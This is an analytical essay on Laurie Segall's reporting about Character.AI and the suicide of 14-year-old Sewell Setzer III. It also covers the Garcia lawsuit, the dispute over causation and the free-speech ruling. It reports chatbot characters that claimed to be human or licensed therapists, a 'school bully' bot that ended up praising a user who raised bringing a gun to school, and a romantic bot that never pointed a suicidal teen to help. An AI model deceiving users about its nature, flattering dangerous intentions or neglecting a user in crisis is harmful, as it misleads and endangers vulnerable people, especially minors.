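# Laurie Segall's reporting on AI companion chatbots: the criticisms and the defence

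## October 2024: what Segall reported and how Character.AI answered

In October 2024, Laurie Segall, an American technology journalist, reported on the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida. He had spent months talking to companion chatbots, AI programs that play a lasting character and are designed for an ongoing personal relationship rather than a task. Segall interviewed his mother, Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI, the company behind the app, and Segall's team tried the app. The company responded to some of Segall's reporting. Other people objected to the coverage of the case more broadly, because they thought it added to alarm that went beyond the evidence, or because it seemed to give one cause for a death that may have had several.

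Segall began covering technology for CNN in 2009 and became its senior technology correspondent. She left in 2019 to co-found a studio, now called Mostly Human Media, which she heads. She had already covered attachment to machines in the studio's first podcast, with early episodes on dating bots and artificial empathy.

The app was Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers. Its users talk to AI characters that they or other users have created. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times' *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024) that the app had more than 20 million users. The company told him that the average user spent more than an hour a day on it, but declined to say how many users were under 18. Americans aged 13 or older could use the app under its terms of service.

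Setzer talked to several characters, but mostly to a user-created one named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October Garcia filed a wrongful-death suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) goes through the 126-page complaint claim by claim. Garcia alleges that the company knew its design would harm a significant number of minors, targeted underage users anyway and failed to take reasonable care of them. Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and she also named the two founders and Google as defendants. Google replied that it had no part in developing Character.AI and had only licensed the technology, which it had not yet used.

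### The coverage

Segall's reporting centred on a long interview with Garcia for "Dear Tomorrow", a new YouTube show from Mostly Human Media. On 24 October the Center for Humane Technology, the advocacy group that had introduced the two women and was advising on the lawsuit, released the full interview in an episode of its own podcast, in which Segall also discussed the case with one of the hosts. The episode description, Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), describes her as having followed the case for months. It also states as fact, in the Center's words rather than Segall's, that chatbots had "abused and manipulated" the boy, which at that point was Garcia's allegation.

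In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Garcia told the story and Segall explained the app to an audience that had mostly never heard of it. Segall called it an "AI fantasy platform" and said it was highly personalized. She said parents tended not to know of it because one of its biggest groups of users was between 18 and 25, though many teenagers also used it. By mid-November she had also given an interview to Scrolling 2 Death, a podcast for parents. In that episode, *A New Era of Addictive Intelligence*, she called on lawmakers to act.

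Much of this rested on Garcia's account and on the boy's chat logs, which Segall later said she had looked through in full. She added her own informal tests of the app, and the company responded most directly to those.

### Bots that passed for people

Segall told CBS News that her team had been trying out the app and that a "psychologist" character often presented itself as a trained medical professional. When the team asked a bot whether it was human, it replied that a human was sitting behind a screen.

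She returned to the first of these tests in a May 2026 episode of her podcast, Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That’s the Problem* (2026). This time she said the psychologist bot kept insisting that it was a real, licensed therapist, even after the testers typed that they knew it was not. "Licensed" is a more serious claim than "trained", because it can be unlawful for a person to claim a licence falsely. Neither the CBS News report nor the podcast included a log of the conversation, so an outsider cannot tell which wording is closer to what the bot wrote.

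The general finding is still easy to believe. Garcia's complaint also alleges that characters insist they are real people and that "therapist" characters pass for licensed professionals. That is weak corroboration, because Segall was by then in close contact with Garcia and her advisers. *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, by Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism, provides better support. She went through the app about a week after the lawsuit and found character profiles that advertised skill in "crisis intervention" and "suicide prevention", with no sign that any real expert had developed them. One had logged more than 15,200 chats. When she asked another for a hotline number, it asked why she needed other humans, and then said it was as smart as a human professional.

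In its defence, the company could point to a disclaimer in every chat reminding users that everything the characters say is made up. Segall mentioned the disclaimer herself but thought it did not settle the matter, because a user could read it and then talk to a bot that contradicted it. The wording also did not rule out a person at the other end making things up, which is roughly what some young users online suspected. The revised disclaimer, which the company announced that same week, rules this out by telling users that this is an AI chatbot "and not a real person".

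It is less clear how much this kind of confusion matters to the Garcia case. Roose, who had seen Setzer's journal and chat logs, wrote in The New York Times that the boy knew he was not talking to a human and became attached anyway. If Roose is right, Segall's tests exposed a real defect in the product, but it may not have been the one that affected Setzer.

### The missing self-harm resource

Segall also tested what happens when a user mentions self-harm. She said other AI companies' bots often respond with a list of resources, but none appeared when she tried it on Character.AI. The company said it had added such a resource. Segall replied in the same CBS News report that her team had not come across it "as of last week".

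Both statements were probably true, although they seem to contradict each other. The resource was a pop-up that directed users to the national suicide prevention lifeline (in the United States, people in distress can call or text 988). According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, the pop-up appeared only when the system detected certain keywords. A tester who used other words would not have seen it.

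Two other journalists found the same gap. Roose held conversations about depression and self-harm on his own account without triggering a pop-up, and he established that the feature had not been active in February, when Setzer died. In Harrison Dupré's first round of 16 conversations, all with bots that promised support to people in mental distress, the pop-up appeared three times, and only in response to two very specific phrases. Many other plain statements of suicidal intent had no effect. The company did not answer the questions she sent, but more phrases began to trigger the pop-up afterwards. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, had in effect already acknowledged the gap when he told Roose that the company was "materially expanding" the list of trigger terms for minors.

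Segall was right in substance on this claim. The company's answer was accurate, but a user in trouble could easily miss the safeguard it described.

### The school bully, and how much a test can prove

In the 2026 podcast, Segall described another experiment, which she did not date. Her team talked to a "school bully" character, and she typed that she was thinking of bringing a gun to school. The bot discouraged her at first, but by the end of the conversation, "I say like four messages later", it was telling her that she was brave. She took this as an example of the systems' general tendency to go in the direction the user wants.

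The story is alarming, but it is a recollection, and the number of messages is a guess. Even a complete log of one bad exchange would prove only that the product can fail in this way, which is worth knowing when it is open to 13-year-olds. It wouldn't establish whether the failure happens in one conversation out of three or one out of ten thousand, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions, and its answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Segall was also pushing the bot, so her test is some evidence of how it responds to a teenager who arrives with a dangerous idea and keeps pressing it, but very little evidence of whether it would bring up such an idea unprompted.

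To estimate a rate, a tester would have to fix the messages in advance, send them to many characters, repeat the runs and count. Harrison Dupré did count, and got three in 16, but from a small sample of bots that she picked because they looked worrying.

In September 2025, the advocacy groups Heat Initiative and Parents Together published research on Character.AI. According to Scrolling 2 Death's *When the Chatbot is the Predator* (2025), it found bots exposing children to sexual grooming and violent content "at an alarming rate". Segall never made a claim about frequency, and this one comes from organisations that campaign for regulation. Later that month, Torney (2025) testified to the US Senate for the ratings organisation Common Sense Media, making the broader claim that AI chatbots, including Meta's, pose "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers. To support the statement that real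 harm was already on record, the written testimony cites newspaper articles, starting with Roose's column on Setzer, so the argument still relied a good deal on the individual case.

### What the company promised for minors

Garcia's central complaint was that the company offered a risky product to children without proper safeguards, and the company conceded a lot in its answer. Ruoti told CBS News that it had protections against sexual content and self-harm and had tailored them with minors in mind, but that "the user experience is the same for any age". The company promised to add stricter features for minors "imminently" and a notice after an hour-long session. Segall said it "remains to be seen" whether the changes would make the app safer for young people.

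The main change came about seven weeks later. On 12 December 2024, Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company had developed a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer conversations away from sensitive or suggestive material. The company took a much bigger step in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". The ban took effect on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The company did not say which news reports it meant, and none of this amounts to an admission about Setzer. But it did stop offering minors the open-ended chat that Segall had been warning about, for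 reasons that went beyond faulty filters.

### The rewritten messages

The company's most pointed answer was about the sexual content of Setzer's chats. Character.AI let users replace a bot's reply with their own text. Ruoti told CBS News that an internal investigation had confirmed that "in a number of instances" the user had done this to make the replies explicit, and that the user, not the character, had written the most sexually graphic ones.

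This is a serious objection to one part of the story. Garcia alleges that the company designed the app to be "hyper-sexualized", and the most explicit lines in the logs would be the obvious evidence for that. If Ruoti is right, those lines don't show what the model produced, and it would be wrong to quote them as if they did.

Roose reported that Setzer had left most of the messages he received unedited. Ruoti's statement covers only sexual content. It does not address how the bot replied when the boy wrote about suicide, or the final exchange, whose meaning was still disputed. It also does not explain why a 14-year-old could carry on a sexual role-play on the app.

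The app took a user's edits into account when it generated later replies, so a message that Setzer never edited may still have been influenced by one that he rewrote. That makes him more of a co-writer than the number of edited messages suggests. But it also means that the editing feature, which the company later restricted, let a child lead the bot towards explicit material.

Outsiders had some way to check the claim, because the app puts an "edited" label beside any reply that a user has changed. The label also limits the claim's use as a general defence. Michigan Public (2024) reported that lawyers in the second lawsuit, which other families brought in December 2024, said none of the chat logs they cited contained edits.

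CBS News printed Ruoti's answer alongside Garcia's and Segall's claims. Segall was less careful when she recalled the logs in the 2026 podcast. She called the chatbot "highly sexualized" and did not mention, at that point, that the company attributed the most explicit lines to the boy, a fact that listeners who knew the case only from her would have needed.

### Who criticised Segall

No known published criticism names Segall, whether from Character.AI's users or anyone else. Most critics addressed the coverage of the case as a whole. The company disputed or qualified particular claims without mentioning her.

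Roose's column comes nearest. He met Garcia at the Mostly Human Media office and described Segall's interview there, in a neutral tone, as part of "a news media tour timed with the filing of her lawsuit". Elsewhere he wrote of "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" growing up around AI and social media, referring to law firms and advocacy groups that were trying to hold technology companies to account. He did not count Segall among them. He reported that some critics saw their efforts as a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat that outruns the evidence for it. Others saw lawyers after money, or a simplistic attempt to blame technology companies for all young people's mental health problems.

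## The argument over what caused Sewell Setzer's death, 2024 to 2026

Roose did not name the critics he had in mind, but doubts about the case were published within a week of the lawsuit. *Is AI To Blame For Teen's Suicide?*, a discussion post on the legal blog Simple Justice on 29 October 2024, asked whether the parents would have seen their son's obsession if they had paid closer attention, and whether it was their job or the company's to save him. Several readers blamed the parents, but one pointed out that they had taken him to a therapist and tried taking his phone away, and was not sure what else they could have done.

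Later reporting favours that reader. Jesse Barron (2025) reported in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, an article for The New York Times Magazine, that the parents had the boy's passcode, limited his screen time and searched his social media once he was in trouble. They found nothing worrying because they had never heard of Character.AI and so did not look for it. The therapist did not know about it either, and recommended less time on social media.

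Other early sceptics questioned the chatbot's importance. Max Read, in *Do we really need chatbots*, wondered how much difference it made that the app ran on AI, when a teenager can withdraw into almost anything on a phone. Brad Berens, in *Move fast and kill kids*, passed on a comment from Benjamin Karney, a psychology professor at UCLA, that Setzer had other challenges and access to a firearm. Berens still thought Setzer had died "in part" because of his relationship with the chatbot.

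"In part" matters because people who say that a chatbot caused this death can mean different things. They may mean that it was the only cause, or that it contributed, raising the chance of his death together with other factors. Or they may mean that the boy told it he was suicidal and it missed a chance to get him help, whatever had made him suicidal. Summaries of the lawsuit also differ. In its press release, Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Garcia, accused the company of "causing the death of a young person", while the Texas broadcaster KVIA reported an allegation that the chatbot had "contributed" to it.

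### What Setzer believed

Roose reported that Setzer knew the bot was not a person, which seems to conflict with the view of Setzer's mother, Garcia. She told KVIA that his journal suggested he had come to see the chatbot's world as more real than his own life. Barron printed more of the journal, in which Setzer wrote that Dany was waiting for him, that he needed to "detach from this reality", and that he would "shift" to Westeros, the fictional land of *Game of Thrones*.

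The two accounts can both be true. Sewell could have known, as Roose says, that no human was typing the replies and still have believed, or half believed, that the character existed somewhere he could go, as his journal suggests. But a private journal is weak evidence of literal belief, particularly from a teenager who had spent months writing in character. Some of the starkest entries also date from the days after his parents had taken his phone.

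### The charge of moral panic

Freethink published the fullest version of the moral-panic argument, *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, in September 2025. The essay groups the Garcia case with earlier lawsuits that blamed young people's deaths on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", the records of Judas Priest, the online game *EverQuest*, and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Those suits generally failed because courts treated the works as protected speech and the families struggled to show that the works had caused the deaths. Character Technologies also raised the protected-speech defence.

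In a moral panic, as Freethink describes it, people keep changing their standards, try one accusation after another, and read ambiguous evidence in the most sinister way. The essay argues that the public story, that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to end his life, had already gone beyond the evidence. It also objects to the attention paid to the erotic chats, which in its view have little to do with why he died but could turn a jury against the company. ITIF, a think tank, has since taken the argument to legislators. *How Policymakers Should and Shouldn't Address Chatbot Safety for Children* counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against writing such laws in a panic.

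The history is a good reason to be slow to believe a claim of this kind, but a poor guide to whether this one is true. Osbourne's song was the same for every listener, whereas the bot replied to Setzer when he told it he wanted to die. Garcia therefore had the bot's replies to her son as evidence, and the earlier families had nothing like that. Video games are a closer comparison because they also respond to the player, but a game character does not usually carry on a private romance for months.

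Freethink also overstates its case by treating it as settled that social media does not damage young people's mental health. Four legal academics who share most of its scepticism are more careful, saying that heavy use has been associated with higher rates of suicidal thoughts but that research has not established a direct causal link.

### Many causes, and what the law asks

Those academics, Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, argued in early 2026, in Techdirt's *Human Problems*, that suicide has no single cause. They write that risk builds from personal, family and social conditions, and that a firearm in the home is strongly associated with higher suicide rates among young people. In Setzer's case they list anxiety and depression, withdrawal from teachers and peers, lateness, severe sleep loss, loneliness and access to a firearm. ClickOrlando's *Artificial intelligence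 company seeks dismissal of lawsuit over 14-year-old's suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the family had stored the firearm in line with Florida law. The academics think it is easier to blame a new technology than to repair school counselling or mental health care.

Their legal argument applies two tests that a negligence claim has to pass. The first, the "but-for" test, is met if the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. They accept that a chatbot might sometimes meet it. The second, proximate cause, requires a link between conduct and injury close enough for the law to assign responsibility. They expect most of these cases to fail the second test, because so many other things come between a general-purpose product and a suicide.

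Nobody tested that prediction on Setzer's case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. In her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), she accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care. But she had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, and owing a duty of care does not establish that the defendants caused the death. The parties then agreed to settle, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury weighed the evidence on causation.

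The Techdirt article argues convincingly against a single cause. It is less convincing when it moves from "many factors" to the claim that technology doesn't cause suicide. It also says that nobody can know for sure why Setzer died, and if so, nobody can rule out the chatbot as a factor. The other factors it lists are also not independent of the app. Setzer downloaded it in April 2023. According to Barron, he gave up basketball that summer, and at the end of August he fell asleep in class the day after a marathon session on the app. Lost sleep and withdrawal may have been ways the app harmed him, in which case they aren't rival explanations.

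The same dates also fit the possibility that Setzer was becoming unwell for other reasons and withdrew into an app that suited him. Roose reported in The New York Times that Setzer was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but, according to his mother, had no serious mental health problems before. He was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder after the trouble at school had begun. One would expect that sequence whether the app harmed him or an illness was just starting.

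### "Not a good reason"

The messages are better evidence than either pattern, and the most quoted one is usually cut short. The exchange began when the Daenerys bot asked, "Have you actually been considering suicide?", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Setzer described a fantasy resembling *Game of Thrones* and said he was afraid of a painful death. The bot replied that he shouldn't talk that way, and that this was "not a good reason" not to go through with it.

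The reply looks appalling if the quotation ends there. ABA Journal stops at that point and describes the reply as appearing to normalise or even encourage his feelings. Tech Justice Law's press release described a bot "actively encouraging suicidal ideation". Freethink prints more of the message, which continues, "You can't think like that! You're better than that!", and then tells him not to even consider it, with narration of sobbing in between. Freethink interprets the awkward sentence to mean that fear of pain is a weak reason to stay alive when there are much better ones. Character Technologies similarly argued in court that the bot had explicitly discouraged suicide, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

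Freethink is right about the message's overall meaning, and journalists who quote only the one sentence mislead their readers. But it still wasn't a good reply, because Setzer had just named something that was holding him back and the bot dismissed it. A frightened 14-year-old might have taken in that sentence and not the protests after it. The published messages don't show how he understood it.

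The opening question can also be read in two ways. Tech Justice Law writes on its page about the case that the system "repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide". The bot did bring the subject up in this exchange, but a worried friend might have asked the same thing, though the friend would have acted differently after hearing yes.

### "Come home"

The last exchange does not mention death. As quoted in Conway's order, Setzer promised to come home to Daenerys, the bot asked him to do so as soon as possible, he asked what if he could come right now, and it answered "please do my sweet king". Garcia's lawyers saw this as a chatbot telling a child to come to it moments before he died. Freethink suggests that the software was following the story literally, with a character asking her lover to return to their fictional home. A commenter on the Simple Justice post made much the same point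 in 2024, adding that a human partner who did not know what "home" meant would have answered the same way.

Barron found that in late 2023 Setzer started to talk about coming home to Daenerys. In one of those chats he apologised for taking so long, and the bot urged him to get there as quickly as possible. He and the bot had been using this language for months, which makes the final messages look less like a chance misunderstanding.

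But Setzer had also spoken earlier of staying alive. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida quotes a chat in which he tells the character, "I'll keep living and trying to get back to you". He also asks her not to hurt herself "either", which suggests that the bot had just asked the same of him. This may well be part of the conversation that Barron describes, because both accounts include the bot's request that he ignore the romantic interest of other women. If so, getting back to her was at that point his reason for staying alive. By February, judging from the journal, it had come to mean leaving his own world. Such a change is very hard to detect with software that relies on wording, because the words stayed much the same.

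Barron describes that weakness. When Setzer typed "kill" or "suicide", the bot tried to dissuade him, once with the line "I would never be able to forgive myself if you ended your life". But when he wrote that he was trying to get to her, it told him to come. A language model produces likely continuations of the text it is given, so it is likely to produce a protest after a statement of suicidal intent and a welcome after a lover's promise to return.

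So the literal reading of the last messages is probably correct about how the software came to write them. But it helps the company less than Freethink supposes, because engineers knew about the problem. Former Google employees told Barron that while developing Meena, an earlier chatbot, they could get it to respond properly to explicit talk of suicide but found indirect talk much harder. The project's head of safety wrote a memo on how the model should handle such situations. He later joined Character.AI, which was founded by the two men who had led the Meena project. The employees spoke anonymously, and their account concerns a different product. But if it is accurate, the founders had good reason to expect that a suicidal user might speak indirectly and that a chatbot might miss the meaning.

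The commenter's comparison with a human partner also omits that Setzer had plainly told the same character he thought about killing himself, and had imagined the two of them dying together. A person who remembered that would have had reason to worry about the word "home". Neither the court's order nor the press accounts establish whether the model still had access to those messages when it produced its last reply.

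### Segall's account of the transcripts

In the May 2026 episode of Mostly Human, Segall said the logs showed that when Setzer talked about wanting to end his life, the chatbot would ask how he would do it "instead of trying to get him to a human". The previous September, Garcia (2025) said in written testimony to the US Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a human who could help.

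The published record on the Daenerys bot supports both women on the main point. The bot protested, asked Setzer whether he had a plan and expressed dismay, but in the excerpts that reporters and the court have printed, it never directs him to a parent, a doctor or a helpline. Segall left out the protests, so a listener who heard only her summary would think the bot responded to talk of suicide with curiosity about the method, when by Barron's account it regularly tried to talk him out of it.

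Segall's description does not fit every bot Setzer used. In September 2023 he told another character, a therapist bot called "Are-you-feeling-okay", that he was thinking of ending his life. Barron reports that it begged him not to, then suggested he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. In context Segall was clearly talking about Daenerys, so she did not say anything false about the therapist bot. But Barron had published the exchange more than six months before her episode, and Segall had said she looked through all of the transcripts. Garcia's testimony confuses the matter further by treating the characters as one "companion" that posed as both a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist.

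The episode is also imprecise about the final messages. In Segall's conversation with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the messages are presented as a wish to join Daenerys "on the other side", a phrase that does not appear in the exchange the court reproduced. The phrase may well capture what Setzer meant, but using it assumes that one of the two readings is correct.

The sceptics have also made errors. The Techdirt article states, citing the complaint, that the system promptly halted Setzer's earlier conversations about suicide. In the chats that Barron describes, the character objects, but the conversation continues and returns to sexual role-play within minutes. The self-harm pop-up came only later.

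### What research can add

If the messages can't settle how much the chatbot contributed, studies of other young people might show how likely such harm is, but so far they mostly show how common the exposure has become. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary by one of the researchers on a study in JAMA Pediatrics, reports that the share of young people who use AI chatbots for mental health advice rose in one year from about one in eight to about one in five. This increase doesn't show whether the advice helped or hurt them.

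Reports of harm are also growing. By July 2026 hundreds of people had contacted Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). That is too many to dismiss as a single odd case. But people who contact a lawyer known for such lawsuits are a self-selected group, and one can't calculate a rate of harm from their reports without knowing how many users had no trouble or would have fallen ill anyway.

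Experts who are worried about the technology admit that the evidence is incomplete. Prinstein (2025), testifying to the Senate for the American Psychological Association, warned of potentially severe psychological harm but said chatbots were shaping young minds in ways "we are only beginning to understand". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for the state legislature, recommends transparency rules for chatbots partly to build the evidence base. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher, told Roose of The New York Times that she did not think AI companionship was inherently dangerous, but that there was evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users and for people going through change, as teenagers often are.

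Freethink proposes that researchers decide in advance what would count as evidence of harm, then test for it with decent sample sizes, clinically validated measures and effects large enough to matter. This is sensible and would guard against the habit of reading every result as confirmation. But a study that found little average effect would not rule out that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. A few vulnerable users could be seriously harmed even if most were unharmed, a possibility the essay allows for.

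The evidence about Setzer himself makes it more likely than not that the chatbot contributed to his death. In his journal he connected his wish to leave the world with the character by name, and he turned to that character in his last minutes. Garcia eventually came to believe that he had been grieving, because by confiscating his phone she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he loved. Her theory would explain the timing, but she arrived at it afterwards, as a bereaved mother, and the same week included probation at school and a punishment meant to last until the end of the school year. Nobody can determine how much each of these contributed.

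### The missed chance to help

The claim that the app missed a chance to help Setzer needs much less proof than the claim that it caused his death, because it depends on what happened after he said he was suicidal, not on why he was. Even Freethink, the chatbot's strongest defender on causation, concedes that the bot "certainly failed to warn anyone" and that a lawyer could argue this was negligent.

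The essay does point out that many people act out fictional emotional crises with chatbots, and a system that reported every one would waste emergency services' time. This is an argument against automatically calling for outside help. It has little force against having the chatbot step out of character and show a child a helpline number, which would interrupt a role-player for a few seconds.

The software could evidently do that much, because "Are-you-feeling-okay" had done it. But the Daenerys character had no safeguard that would override its role, and such a safeguard might still have failed. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, warns that small changes of wording or a long conversation can defeat a chatbot's protections against self-harm. Setzer's conversation with Daenerys went on for months, and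 much of it was in code.

It is also uncertain whether he would have taken the advice. Five months before he died, the therapist bot suggested a hotline and told him to keep going, and he answered that it really didn't understand.

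## The free-speech objection and the end of the lawsuit, November 2024 to January 2026

Even if a jury had decided that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, Garcia might still have lost. The First Amendment restrains the government, including courts that order one private party to pay another damages for speech. It protects nearly all speech, with a few exceptions such as incitement and obscenity. If a chatbot's messages are speech and none of these exceptions applies, a negligence or product liability claim based on what the messages said may fail, however much harm they did.

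Three weeks after Garcia sued, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2024) made this argument in *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank. He pointed to two earlier lawsuits over deaths, one about an Ozzy Osbourne song and one about a magazine article. In both, the courts required the families to meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement, under which the speaker must have intended the words to produce imminent lawless action and the words must have been likely to produce it. Under that test, Garcia would have had to prove that the defendants meant her son to die, which Calvert thought highly unlikely. He added that the company could deny that death was a likely result, since thousands of minors apparently used the app and only one had died by suicide.

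His point about intent is strong, because nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at the company wanted a user to die. His point about numbers is weaker, because it counts every teenager on the app. The test is about particular words and how a listener was likely to act on them, and this listener had told the bot he was thinking about suicide.

Calvert expected Garcia's lawyers to reply that a realistic, interactive chatbot is more dangerous than a song. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about video games in 2011, but Calvert left open whether judges would see chatbots differently.

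### The company's defence and the lawyers' replies

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, explains that the company's lawyers relied heavily on users' right to receive speech because it lets a judge avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or the people who made it. In a later brief, quoted by the National Constitution Center, the company argued that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". It also warned that a victory for Garcia would have a chilling effect on the generative AI industry.

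Character Technologies also denied that Character.AI was a product. It said that it provided a service and that the ideas in a conversation were not products. This mattered because product liability is strict. A company that sells a defective product is liable for the damage even if it took reasonable steps to prevent it, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025).

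Garcia's lawyers answered that the First Amendment does not cover text that a machine predicts. Even if it did, they argued, it would not protect outputs as harmful as these, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). One of the lawyers, Matthew Bergman, said in WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI*, "The First Amendment protects speech, not words." In his view, only sentient human beings can produce speech in the constitutional sense.

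Another reply avoids that question by blaming the app's design. Camille Carlton, policy director of the group advising on the case, made this argument in Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024). She said the company had deliberately made its bots seem human to keep people online, and that a bot might apologise for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner. On the same podcast, Meetali Jain, another of Garcia's lawyers, described creating test characters with instructions not to kiss or engage in sexual activity. She said the bots overrode the instructions within minutes. If so, the problem lay partly in the underlying model, not only in what users asked for.

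### What the judge decided

In May 2025, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway found that the company had compared its characters to video-game characters and to people on social media without explaining how they were alike.

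Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett had written that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human choice about expression. She wondered whether the same would be true if a platform's owners told an AI to remove "hateful" posts and left it to decide what was hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second example, at least at that stage.

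The judge said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She did not hold that it wasn't speech, and the company could have raised the defence again. Its spokesperson accurately told Futurism that the court was "not ready to rule on all" of its arguments. Tech Justice Law overstates the ruling when it writes that the judge concluded chatbot outputs do not reflect the human intent needed to count as speech.

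Conway was more definite about product liability. Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but some have let people sue over the design of an app. In one Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed over faults in the chatbot app's design, but not over the "ideas or expressions" it conveyed. The design complaints she listed were the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content.

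This limit applied only to the product claims. Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. That claim depends on what the characters wrote, so the messages themselves could still be a basis for liability.

### FIRE's objection

A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but the judge can allow an appeal if a higher court's answer to a debatable legal question might shorten the litigation. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group known as FIRE, supported the request. So did two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their own *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

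FIRE (2025) argued in its brief that arranging words to convey a message is about as clear an example of speech as there is. It said developers make expressive choices when they select training material and adjust a model's responses, and users make more when they steer the conversation. Nobody was claiming rights for the chatbot itself. FIRE compared Setzer's chats to interactive fan fiction, or to talking with an impersonator dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character, both of which the First Amendment would protect.

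FIRE also worried about where Conway's reasoning could lead. If AI output isn't speech, a government might forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of answers about military history. The output couldn't be defamatory either, though several people have sued AI companies for defamation.

These are good reasons not to exclude all AI output from the First Amendment. They help the company less in this case, because not every use of speech is lawful. An impersonator who carried on a sexual conversation with a 14-year-old could not expect playing a character to protect him. Garcia told the Senate that an adult who sent her son the same messages would be in prison. A court could therefore accept most of FIRE's argument about AI in general and still have to decide whether the First Amendment protected sexual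 role-play with a child.

FIRE also cited a ruling that casts doubt on the line between design and content. Some plaintiffs suing a video-game company had said it could fix the harmful features without changing any content. The judge compared this to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and then claiming that the order didn't affect their books' content. The comparison is hard to rebut for features such as a character's personality or its habit of flattering the user, because the design is largely a tendency to produce certain words. It is much weaker for an age check, which a company can add without changing any dialogue.

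Some critics of the ruling accepted its distinction between the app's design and its characters' words. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer found it hard to think of anything more expressive than words written to answer a person's questions, and noted that Conway herself had referred to "expressions" within the app. But she thought Conway was right to let the product claims go forward on matters such as age checks and not on what the characters wrote.

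Conway refused the appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would continue even if a higher court reversed her, and that the higher court couldn't treat the matter as a pure question of law because it would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations.

### Which of Segall's findings the objection touches

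Calvert, FIRE and Bambauer wrote about the lawsuit and the ruling, not about Segall. But Conway's distinction helps to sort Segall's findings by how far a free-speech defence could apply to them.

The free-speech objection hardly applies to the missing self-harm resource, which is a matter of design. It closely resembles the missing reporting mechanisms that Conway named among her examples, though she did not mention it. The company could show a helpline notice outside the fiction without changing anything Daenerys said.

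The free-speech objection is strongest for the romantic and sexual messages, because they are content. Under Conway's ruling, Garcia could not base a product claim on the messages themselves, but she could base one on the lack of an age check that might have kept a 14-year-old away from them. When Segall posed as someone thinking of taking a gun to school, the "school bully" character praised her bravery, and that praise is also content. If a court treated such praise as protected speech, a family suing over it might well have to meet the incitement test, including its intent requirement.

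A bot's claim to be human is harder to classify as content or design. "I am a real person" is a statement, which makes it content. But if many characters make the same claim, the company has either trained them to do it or failed to stop them, which sounds like design. Conway treated human mannerisms as design. She also let Garcia sue for deceptive trade practices over characters that insisted they were real and others that posed as mental health professionals. But she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Setzer believed the therapist characters were licensed.

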